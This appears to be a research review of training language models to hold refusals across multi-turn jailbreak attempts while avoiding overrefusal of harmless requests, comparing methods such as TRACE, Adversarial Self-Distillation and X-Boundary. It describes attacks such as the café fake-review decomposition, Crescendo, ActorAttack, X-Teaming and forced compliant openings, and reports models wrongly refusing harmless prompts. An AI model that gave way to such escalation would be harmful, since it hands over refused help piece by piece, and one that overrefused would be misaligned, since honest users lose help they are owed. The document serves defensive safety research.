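# Training language models to keep refusing under multi-turn pressure without refusing harmless requests

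## What it means for a refusal to hold over a whole conversation

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to a user's messages. Developers also train it to turn down some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. Here, a refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give the help the user asked for. Overrefusal is the mistake of refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the definition common among large developers, which counts a refusal as a mistake whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible.

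Researchers have mostly studied refusals one message at a time, but a user can also seek harmful help over several messages, each of which may look harmless. This is called a multi-turn attack, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A refusal holds if the model still withholds the help at the end of the conversation, however the user has rearranged the request. A model that refuses everything meets this standard, so the property is worth having only if the model also keeps answering ordinary users in equally long conversations.

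### How developers train a model to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a model reply, and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive word of that reply more probable. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that making these roughly 5% of the training pairs is enough to get safe replies to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. Including too many can make the model refuse safe prompts, as happened with heavily safety-tuned Llama models in work cited by *RISA* (2026).

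Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation. They write the training objective as a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful } x}\ell(x,\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless } x}\ell(x,\text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the model gives the target reply a high probability and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful examples count. Nothing in this objective marks which words made a request harmful. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents also contains an office, some documents and the phrase "explain the steps", and the training ties all of it to refusal. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o strip the harm from the training requests and keep the rest. A Llama 3 variant refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 100% after training on harmful examples alone.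 With $\alpha$ at 0.2, so that harmless examples carried most of the weight, it still refused 71%. The cleaned requests sit as close to the harmful training data as harmless text can, which makes this a near-worst case, but the mechanism is plain enough.

In preference training, developers take two replies to the same request, mark one as better, and train the model towards it. For safety, the better reply to a harmful request is the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the chat model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

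Developers can also take the reward from a judge, meaning a model or classifier that labels replies as harmful, safe or a refusal. The chat model writes its own replies, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. In a supervised stage, a reasoning model answers safety-related requests with the written policy in front of it, a judge model filters out unsafe answers, and the new model learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. In the RL stage each reply then earns

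$$r = h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Take some invented numbers. A very useful but clearly dangerous answer might have $h=0.9$ and $s=0$, and earns nothing. A curt refusal with $h=0.2$ and $s=1$ earns 0.2, and a refusal that points to a safe alternative might earn 0.6.

This reward depends on what the reply contains, whereas older refusal training depended on how the request looked. For example, Yuan and colleagues worded the same technical question about igniting fireworks in two ways and put both to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. A multi-turn attack exploits this weakness by using messages that do not sound suspicious.

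Another way to keep a model from refusing everything is to make the reward for refusing depend on the request. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use classifiers to label both the request and the reply. The model gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses the same amount when it does the opposite.

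Any of these methods becomes adversarial training when developers add requests that an attacker has built to make the model fail, paired with correct responses. The model in training is then the defender. It matters a good deal whether the attacks are updated during training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training on a static set of harmful prompts from training in which the adversary keeps optimising its attacks against the current model. A defender trained on a static set may learn to resist little beyond the attacks in that set.

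### A refused request that comes back in pieces

Suppose a café owner asks a chat model to write fifteen glowing reviews in the voices of invented customers, to post on a review site. The model declines because the reviews would deceive people. The owner drops the request and asks what customers tend to praise in a good café. The model answers, as it should. The owner then asks for a sample review to show new staff, then for one a student might write, then for one a retired couple might write. A dozen messages later, the owner has all fifteen reviews without having repeated the request the model refused.

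Every one of the later messages could come from someone with an honest purpose. A writing teacher, for example, might ask for one scene in several voices. The last few replies are wrong because of the opening message, and a judge who saw only the final exchange would have no grounds for objecting to it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about users in distress, where earlier signs of intent can change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary alone. OpenAI trained the model to use that context and reported 50% better safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with ordinary chats broadly unchanged. But a model that has come to treat a subject as suspect will also wrongly refuse honest users, such as a café owner who never mentioned fake reviews and sends several of the same messages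 only to learn what customers like.

An escalation strategy is an attacker's general plan for moving from harmless talk to the goal of the attack. The café owner's strategy was to break the product into parts and give each part a new purpose. Researchers have tested models against many other strategies, and the attacker had much more freedom in some tests than in others.

The simplest tests use fixed prompts, a list of single messages sent to every model, each in a fresh conversation. A replayed dialogue sends a stored series of user messages in order, whatever the model replies. An adaptive attacker chooses each message based on the replies so far. In the café example, a replayed dialogue corresponds to an owner who wrote all the messages beforehand, and an adaptive attacker to one who reads each answer and looks for the next opening.

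Replaying fixed user messages can be enough to expose many failures. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn medical scenarios in which a user with a serious condition announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication advice, and then follows up twice. The user's messages were written in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies, though each model saw its own earlier replies. Across the 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies gave unsafe guidance, and the share rose to 63.0% at the second turn before falling to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. An automated judge labeled the replies, and it agreed with physicians on 94.3% of the ones they checked.

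In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive attacker from several cooperating models that plan the conversation, write the messages, score the replies and revise messages that did badly. It succeeded on 94.3% of test goals against GPT-4o, compared with 12.5% to 70.5% for three single-turn methods. Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not directly compare published multi-turn success rates because studies differ in their goals, turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

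### What the main benchmarks measure

Two quantities recur in this field. Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful reply, as scored by a judge. Benign compliance is the share of harmless test requests that the model answers. Five resources supply most of the numbers:

- HarmBench measures how often an attack gets a model to carry out harmful behaviours from a list of 510, of which 400 involve text alone and 110 involve images.
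- WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced as training data, holds 262,000 request-and-reply pairs that cross harmful and harmless aims with plain and adversarial wording, so that it can separate a model's reaction to the aim from its reaction to the disguise.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measures how often a model refuses 250 safe questions that borrow the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and adds 200 unsafe questions as a contrast.
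- OR-Bench measures the same mistake at scale, with 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to expose models that answer everything.
- X-Teaming measures how often an adaptive multi-turn attacker reaches HarmBench's harmful goals.

Even the overrefusal rate depends on whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model first declines or objects and then answers. The original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions in their XSTest benchmark and partially refused another 21.6%, so its overrefusal rate was either 38% or nearly 60%. XSTest has since become easy for strong models, so a high score on it is now weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests.

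Of these five, only X-Teaming is about conversations. This is typical of the field. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) observes that safety evaluations still mostly test single turns. Part of the problem with testing single turns is arithmetic.

### From errors per reply to errors per conversation

Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the model's reply. The history $h_t$ consists of all earlier messages and replies plus the new message $u_t$. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the risk of a dialogue as the expected number of unsafe replies over $T$ turns:

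$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\left(a_t \text{ is unsafe given } h_t\right),$$

where each probability is an average over the histories that can arise by that turn. The history enters twice. It affects what the model writes, and it affects whether that reply counts as unsafe, as with the café owner's last few requests. It also contains the model's own earlier replies, so a change to the model changes the conversations in which it will later find itself.

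Often one wants to know how likely it is that something goes wrong at all. Assume, as a simplification, that every turn carries the same chance of failure $p$ and that turns are independent of one another. The chance of getting through all $T$ turns without a failure is then $(1-p)^T$, and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

A model that fails on 2% of turns looks good on a single-turn test. But its chance of never failing over 20 turns under attack is $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$, so about 33% of such dialogues contain at least one unsafe reply. The expected number of unsafe replies is $20\times 0.02=0.4$.

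The same calculation applies to harmless users. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless messages will refuse at least once in about 18% of harmless 20-turn dialogues, because $1 - 0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$.

| Error rate per turn | Over 5 turns | Over 20 turns | Over 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

For 99% of 20-turn dialogues to be free of either error, the error rate per turn would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one reply in 2,000. A test with 250 prompts is too small to measure a rate that low.

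The turns of a conversation are not independent, as the medical dialogues show. If they were, unsafe rates of 26.4%, 63.0% and 53.1% over the three turns would leave about 87% of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. Jamil and Schmitt found only 71.6%, because failures cluster in the same conversations. They cluster partly because some models were far weaker than others. The share of safe openings that later collapsed ranged from 24.4% for the best model to 96.2% for the worst. Compounding the first-turn rate of 26.4% over three turns would predict about 60%, which is too low because risk rose after the first turn. We can't know in advance which effect will be larger. The expected number of unsafe replies, about 1.4 per conversation here, is the sum of the three rates whether or not the turns are independent.

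Refusing one request can change how a model responds to the next. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave nine commercial models an exaggerated request designed to be refused, then a smaller version of it, and compared the results with asking for the smaller version directly. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after the exaggerated one, up from 29.3% when asked directly, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The requests were for critical opinions about kinds of institution, not anything dangerous, and the gain did not carry over to requests that models had refused on public benchmarks. The study is therefore weak evidence about attacks, but good evidence that earlier turns affect a model's later behaviour and that the direction of the effect differs between model families.

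*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models on 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that false refusals also rose as the conversation went on. It attributes the rise to a growing mismatch between the model's actual replies and what the later prompts presuppose. If such a rise is common, a 1% false-refusal rate measured on opening messages understates how often a refusal will interrupt a long harmless conversation.

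A weaker form of the compounding formula still holds without independence. Li and colleagues show that if the chance of a failure, given none so far, is at least $p$ at every turn, then the chance of at least one failure over $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. An attacker who can keep the per-turn chance above some small floor will therefore succeed given enough turns. Testers can measure this by recording the turn at which each conversation first fails. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does so for models that handle images and text, using survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine. A tester could draw the same survival curve for harmless conversations by recording the first false refusal.

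Both errors have to be measured over whole dialogues. Single-prompt results, even a low attack success rate and high benign compliance, do not establish that refusals hold or that an ordinary user can finish a long piece of work. Measuring only one error over dialogues is not enough, because a model can resist attackers for longer by refusing more requests of every kind as the conversation lengthens, and a single-message test of overrefusal would miss this.

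Researchers hold five different views on what kind of training would reduce both errors. Some think fixed single-turn examples are enough, provided that training acts on the right parts of the reply. Others want the model to learn from whole dialogues, recorded or simulated, like the 30,000 conversations that Rahman and colleagues released with their attacker. A third group thinks any fixed collection is already out of date when it is released, and favours co-training, in which attacker and defender learn against each other in the same run. Liu and colleagues let one model play both parts, which is called self-play. A fourth group thinks a model should learn to reason about the real-world consequences of its answer before giving it, so that the wording of the request matters less. A fifth would not rely on the model's refusals, and would add a guard, a separate classifier that checks the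 conversation and can block a message or a reply.

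## The case for fixed single-turn examples, if training acts in the right place

A developer who takes this view does not have to guess how an attacker will escalate. There is no obvious limit to the possible strategies, but an attacker with a given goal needs much the same answer at the end of each one. Someone who wants a phishing email needs the model to write one, whether the conversation began with a novel or with a question about office security. If training makes that answer unlikely, the preceding conversation should matter much less. Li and colleagues built their method, TRACE, on this argument, and they point out that training on dialogues covers only the strategies those dialogues contain. Training on fixed examples also takes little data and compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with TRACE took 400 requests and about three hours on one GPU, without an attacker model.

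Ordinary refusal training already uses single-turn examples, and multi-turn attacks defeat it. Proponents argue that ordinary training acts in the wrong place. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but standard preference losses score the reply as a whole. Suppose a harmful reply opens with "Sure", and training cuts the probability of that opening from 50% to 1% but leaves every later probability unchanged. The harmful reply is now 50 times less likely, which greatly improves the loss. But if the model still writes "Sure", it continues exactly as before.

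Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, observed something close to this. They took a version of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had hardened with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on a wide range of attacked requests, and forced its replies to begin with the first few tokens of a compliant answer. With no forced opening, the model almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, it almost never refused directly. It mostly produced loops or stopped early, and sometimes complied.

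They also prove that a loss computed on fixed replies can't rule this out. Two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after a given compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour in one context can vary independently of its behaviour in another. That isn't true of real networks, which use the same parameters in every context, so experiments are needed to find out how trained models behave.

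### Three places to act

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, act on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. The cosine between two such lists measures their similarity: 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. An earlier method, circuit breaking, trains the model until its representation of a harmful exchange no longer resembles the original one. Lu and colleagues found that harmless borderline questions, such as one about the effects of meth on the body, have representations mixed in with the harmful ones and suffer the same treatment. X-Boundary therefore trains on three losses at once:

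1. An erase loss, the average of $\max(0,\cos(R_{\text{new}}(\text{harmful}),R_{\text{old}}(\text{harmful})))$, pushes the representation of each harmful request and answer away from where it was in the original model.
2. A separate loss, the average of $\max(0,\cos(R_{\text{new}}(\text{refusal}),R_{\text{old}}(\text{borderline})))$, pushes refusals away from harmless borderline exchanges. It uses refusals because erased harmful content tends to end up where the refusals are.
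3. A retain loss, the average distance between $R_{\text{new}}$ and $R_{\text{old}}$, holds harmless exchanges, borderline exchanges and existing refusals in place.

The erase and separate losses dominate early in training, and the retain loss dominates later. The borderline examples are 500 prompts from OR-Bench with answers by GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues also argue theoretically that more tightly clustered representations are faster to learn, though their argument gives no bound on attack success. Training did converge 26% sooner on Llama-3-8B and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B.

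TRACE acts on the probabilities of individual tokens. Each training example has a harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply. For the safe reply, the method first works out which tokens matter to the refusal by comparing two frozen models. One is the original chat model. The other is a public copy from which someone has removed the "refusal direction", a pattern in the representations that earlier research linked to refusing. Token $j$ gets the score

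$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{original}}(y_j)-\log\pi_{\text{ablated}}(y_j),$$

which is high when the original model finds the token much more likely than the copy does. TRACE then adds credit for what follows, at a discount $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1},$$

with $G=0$ after the last token. The quantity $G_j$ is called a discounted return, by analogy with reinforcement learning.

For example, the two-token reply "I cannot" might have invented scores of 1.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot". With $\lambda=0.5$, the return for "cannot" is 2, since nothing follows it, and the return for "I" is $1.2+0.5\times 2=2.2$, so "I" ranks first despite its lower score. In general, an opening token with score $a$ ranks above a following token with a higher score $b$ when $a>(1-\lambda)b$, so "I" needed a score above 1 here. With a score of 0.8, its return would have been 1.8 and "cannot" would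 have stayed ahead.

TRACE next compares each return with the median for that reply and converts the difference into a weight, which stays between about 0.46 and 1.54 in the smaller models' settings. In the example, "I" would get about 1.13 and "cannot" about 0.87, before some further adjustments. Training then raises the probability of each token in proportion to its weight. This puts more of the training on the start of the refusal, where the model could still have complied.

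For the rejected reply, TRACE picks up to ten positions where the harmful token's probability has risen most relative to the original model. Lowering only that token's probability could leave a synonym available, so the method pushes the model away from a mixture of the token and the model's ten most likely alternatives. This may suppress the alternatives less than it appears to. According to Li and colleagues' derivation, at their settings a direct step lowers the model's scores for the alternatives only if the listed tokens together hold less than half of the probability. Otherwise it raises them, and the ten most likely tokens often hold more than half. Some of the alternatives may also be harmless.

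A last term protects general ability. The gradient of the loss sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so TRACE penalises its size:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rejected}}+\lambda_{\text{ret}}\left\|\nabla\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rejected}}\right)\right\|.$$

Other methods usually mix in ordinary requests and answers for this purpose, which protects mainly the abilities those examples cover.

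Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) uses the model's own behaviour when nobody is attacking it as the training signal. In each round, Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack the current model with several single-turn methods, making about 228,000 attempts, and keep a sample of the attacks that work. The model being trained, called the student, receives an attacked request and writes a reply. A frozen copy of it, called the teacher, receives the plain request followed by the same partial reply. If a judge scores the student's reply as harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. For example, the student may have written "Sure, here is" under attack. Given the plain request and those same words, the teacher may give a higher probability to turning back to a refusal, and training makes the student more likely to do the same.

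The distance between the student's next-token probabilities $p$ and the teacher's $q$ is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. On harmless prompts, the same comparison keeps the student close to its earlier behaviour. At the end of the round, the student becomes the new starting model and the attacks begin again, so ASD's examples are single messages but are not fixed. ASD still belongs with this view because it tries to correct how the model continues a reply, whatever led the model to begin it.

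ASD comes with a guarantee about recovery. Let $r(w)$ be the probability that a model eventually refuses after it has already written the words $w$, and let $K(w)$ be the total divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the reply. Then

$$|r_{\text{student}}(w)-r_{\text{teacher}}(w)|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}.$$

If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and $K(w)$ is 0.02, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. If $K(w)$ is 2, the bound allows their recovery rates to differ by 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The teacher must also recover for the bound to be useful, so the researchers gave the Llama teacher an extra instruction saying that the request was harmful. The loss they train on only approximates $K(w)$, because it averages over tokens and groups together all tokens except the teacher's 100 most likely.

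### What would have to be true for the training to transfer

Li and colleagues are candid that no loss on a finite set of examples can limit the risk of a dialogue without further assumptions. Two models can match perfectly on every training request while one is unsafe at every turn of an attack and the other at none. This applies to TRACE as much as to any other method. Their theorem sets out what would close the gap. With $R_T$ again the expected number of unsafe replies over $T$ turns,

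$$R_T\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $B$ is a risk budget. Go through the conversations that an attacker has with the trained model, and at each point in each reply ask how much probability the original model would have put on an unsafe next token. $B$ is the expected total.
- $\rho$ is coverage, the share of $B$ that falls at points with a counterpart in the training data, meaning a point in a rejected reply to a request with the same harmful intent, where training has suppressed the unsafe tokens.
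- $\Delta$ is suppression. At those counterparts, training has cut the unsafe probability by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$.
- $\varepsilon$ is transfer slack. It allows for differences between a training request and a conversation with the same intent, up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the trained model and the same again in the original.
- $L$ is leakage, the total increase in unsafe probability at points that training did not cover.

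Suppose coverage is 80%, training cuts the unsafe probability tenfold, and the two slack factors together come to 2. Then a fifth of the unsafe probability remains at the covered points, and the bound is $1-0.8\times(1-0.2)=0.36$ of the budget, plus leakage. If the slack factors came to 10, the tenfold cut would not lower the bound. Even perfect suppression would leave the 20% of the budget that training never covered.

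The theorem assumes that every unsafe reply contains at least one token that counts as unsafe where it appears, so that training has a token to suppress. A second theorem, which connects the bound to TRACE's treatment of rejected replies, also assumes that training lowers the probability of every unsafe token on its list and doesn't raise the probability of any unsafe token left off. If the listed tokens account for 90% of the unsafe probability and training cuts their share tenfold, the total falls only about fivefold, because the other 10% doesn't change.

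The argument depends mostly on the assumption about slack. Roughly, the assumption is that the user's aim determines how ready a model is to help, and that the surrounding conversation changes this only by a limited amount. The café owner's fake reviews are a hard case because nothing in the wording of the last few requests connects them to a training example about deceptive reviews. The model would have to carry the intent forward from the opening message. If it doesn't, the slack is large or the training examples don't cover the case.

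The theorem is best read as a list of quantities to measure. Li and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded, and did not estimate coverage, slack, leakage or token-level suppression for any model. The budget applies the original model to conversations held with the trained one, so staying under it does not prove that the trained model is safer than the original was. And since $B$ adds up probabilities over tokens, it can exceed the number of turns, in which case the bound may permit every reply to be unsafe.

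### What happened under attack

TRACE provides the most direct test. Li and colleagues drew 400 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and trained five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The safe replies were short refusals with a median length of 14 words, and the training data contained no dialogue. The team then ran seven multi-turn attacks. Two were replayed dialogues, and five used an adaptive attacker. One of those five, Crescendo, moves from harmless questions to the goal in small steps. An attack counted as a success if a judge found any reply in the conversation harmful. The baselines were seven other training methods run on the same 400 requests, but none was a co-trained defender.

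TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Its rate averaged 28.98%, compared with 51.88% for the best baseline on each model.

| Model | Before training | Best baseline | TRACE | TRACE under X-Teaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.26% | 53.13% | 26.55% | 44.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.87% | 58.91% | 27.14% | 33.96% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.45% | 49.90% | 27.31% | 76.73% |
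| Qwen-3.5-27B | no usable figure | 42.76% | 29.49% | 63.52% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.14% | 54.68% | 34.43% | 50.94% |

*The first three columns of figures are mean attack success rates over the seven multi-turn attacks, from Li and colleagues' results.*

Fixed examples do little on their own. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven baselines raised the mean attack success rate. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven raised it, by 7 to 12 points. Every method used the same data, so the difference in results must come from how each method used it.

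Removing parts of TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the token weighting accounts for most of its benefit. Without the weighting, the mean rose from 27.14% to 50.37%, whereas without the treatment of rejected replies it rose only to 34.91%. Adding the weighting to DPO cut its mean from 58.91% to 41.25% with almost no extra training time. The discount also affected the results. The mean was 27.14% at $\lambda=0.5$, compared with 43.55% at $\lambda=0$, which scores each token by itself, and 40.26% at $\lambda=0.9$, which counts tokens much further ahead. Dropping the gradient penalty made the model even harder to attack, at 20.89%, but lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

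These gains look real to me only in part as large as the headline, for reasons that lie in the set-up.

The researchers chose TRACE's settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same attacks on which they report results, but ran the baselines at default or previously published settings. The results on the other four models therefore fairly test whether TRACE's settings transfer to new models, but not whether they transfer to new attacks. W-DOOR, the strongest baseline on the smaller models, ran without its token weights or harmless examples on the two largest.

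Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. All seven multi-turn rates for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, so the table leaves that cell empty, and any claim about improvement on that model is unreliable. W-DOOR's results on Qwen-3.6-27B match its Llama-3.1-8B results on six of the seven attacks. If those are wrong, the best baseline for that model could be lower than 54.68%. Three baselines also have the same rate on Gemma-3-1B as on Qwen-3.5-9B for one of the replayed attacks. TRACE's main results contain one match too, a 43.33% success rate for the adaptive attack STAR on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B, but this may be chance, since the STAR test had only 150 items. TRACE's lead over the baselines is wide enough that a few wrong figures would probably not erase it, though they do make its exact size doubtful.

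X-Teaming remained by far the hardest attack to resist, with a mean success rate of 53.96% across the five models after TRACE training. On Qwen-3.5-9B it still succeeded on 76.73% of goals, down from 94.97%. The attack used about 70 turns per goal. If turns were independent, those two rates would correspond to failing on about 4.2% of turns before training and 2.1% after, so training would have roughly halved the per-turn risk. On Llama-3.1-8B the same calculation gives a fall from about 3.5% to 0.6%. These conversions are rough, but they show how a model can improve on each turn and still be easy to break over a long attack. TRACE also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse about three times as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before.

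The evidence for ASD covers only single-turn attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and counted a request as broken if any of five attack methods succeeded. ASD reduced the number of broken requests from 100 to 14 on Qwen2.5-14B and from 100 to 8 on Llama-3-8B. With DAT, the counts were 44 and 47, respectively. Much of the lead over DAT comes from one attack, PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a much stronger version of PAIR than DAT's developers had, and those developers had reported only 18 broken requests for the same Qwen model. ASD's Llama result is the best of several rounds, chosen using the test itself, and three rounds later the count had risen back to 16. Both ASD models answered far fewer harmless prompts than the original models.

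ASD is meant to help a model recover after a forced opening, and it did so on Qwen but not clearly on Llama. On Qwen, the ASD model kept a substantial share of its refusals under openings where the DAT model had lost its refusals. On Llama, both models complied after about 9% of eight-token openings, and the DAT model refused outright more often, at 16% against 6%. In a multi-turn attack, as after a forced opening, the model has already been helpful for a while, so better recovery might carry over to dialogues, but these experiments don't show whether it does. Applying ASD to a dialogue would also require giving the teacher a plain statement of the attacker's goal, which a developer running simulated attacks would have.

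Lu and colleagues used X-Boundary to reduce the success rates of two multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B. The rate for ActorAttack, which approaches its goal through people and things connected with it, fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, and the rate for Crescendo fell from 34% to 10%. Circuit breaking did equally well against both attacks but refused more harmless prompts. On a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, ActorAttack succeeded 34% of the time against X-Boundary and 77.5% of the time against circuit breaking.

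But X-Boundary's training data included multi-turn attacks. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B measured how much they contributed, using the erase and retain losses without the separate loss or the borderline examples.

| Attack | Before training | Single-turn harmful data | Single-turn and multi-turn harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 76.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
| RedQueen | 39.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
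| Crescendo | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% |

Single-turn data accounted for most of the improvement against RedQueen, which presents a harmful aim as an effort to prevent harm, and for more than half of it against Crescendo. It helped little against ActorAttack. The multi-turn examples came from a dataset released by ActorAttack's developers, so the large drop in that row partly reflects training on the same kind of attack. When Li and colleagues trained X-Boundary on their 400 single-turn examples, ActorAttack still succeeded on 57.25% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B, barely below the untrained model's 58.17%. TRACE reduced this to 22.14% with the same examples. Acting on the right tokens can evidently replace some of the benefit of training on dialogues, at least on that model. Li and colleagues did not train TRACE on dialogues, so it is unknown how much of the remaining risk, especially under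 X-Teaming, such training would remove.

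## The case for training on multi-turn dialogues

X-Teaming still reached more than half of its goals after TRACE training, as researchers who favour training on dialogues would expect. A model trained on single requests learns to refuse at the start of a conversation, but in a multi-turn attack it has to refuse after several friendly exchanges. By then it may have explained the background, accepted a fictional setting or written a first draft. The model predicts its next words from all of this earlier text, so a run of helpful replies makes another helpful reply more likely.

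*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as covariate shift, meaning that the inputs a model trains on differ from those it meets in use. According to the paper, this happens even in training on dialogues if developers train only on the last turn. The history also matters for spotting an attack. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that involves no training, and it could detect over 70% of multi-turn attacks only at the second turn or later.

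He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, measured the effect of conversation history more directly. They took conversations in which an attack had succeeded, deleted one earlier exchange, and had the model answer the same final message again. For 47.1% of the deleted exchanges, the new answer was safe. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since the model samples a new answer each time, but the figure is hard to explain if only the final request matters.

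### How researchers build the data

Researchers usually start with a list of harmful goals. An attacker model pursues each goal in conversation with a target model, and a judge finds the first harmful reply. The researchers replace that reply with a refusal and train on the result. The earlier, harmless answers stay in the history, so the model learns to refuse partway through a conversation even after it has been helping.

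The training set also needs harmless dialogues. If every long conversation in it ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever a conversation is long. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Lu and colleagues used two ordinary instruction dialogues for every attack dialogue. The ordinary dialogues came from sources such as UltraChat, a large collection of everyday conversations. This mix teaches the model not to refuse because of length alone, but it may not teach it to tell a dishonest café owner from an honest one who sends nearly the same messages.

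Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), who developed ActorAttack, introduced the first widely used collection, SafeMTData, in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. They built its 1,680 dialogues from 600 harmful goals, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the dialogues cut ActorAttack's success rate from 78% to 32%. Circuit breaking lowered it further, to 28% with single-turn data and 16.5% with the dialogues. The researchers also found that the model became less helpful as it became safer, and suggested that rewarding each step of the dialogue might help.

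Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train on a much larger scale. They ran X-Teaming on 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, across 13 categories of risk, and obtained 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns. They then fine-tuned two models on 14,000 of these, together with ordinary instruction data. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Training data | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, full budget | ActorAttack |
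|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80.5% | not given | 44.0% |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% | 18.9% |

*Attack success rates from Rahman and colleagues. The full budget allows 50 attack plans and 10 turns per goal. The first column comes from the paper's text and apparently reflects a smaller budget.*

Each dataset protected best against the attack that generated it. XGuard-Train improved the model's resistance to both attacks, so the model learned something more general than how to resist one attack. But X-Teaming still succeeded about half the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's success rate from 79.2% to 40.9%, while SafeMTData left it at 77.4%.

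He and colleagues wrote two kinds of safe reply. They ran their own trained attacker on 5,000 harmful prompts and used the deletion test to find the earlier turns that had made a difference. If the model's reply at one of these turns was harmless in itself, they rewrote it to stay helpful but with a narrower scope and a warning against misuse. If the reply was already harmful, they replaced it with a refusal that offered a safe alternative. This gave about 7,000 pairs of better and worse replies for DPO, including 2,248 from the harmless-looking turns.

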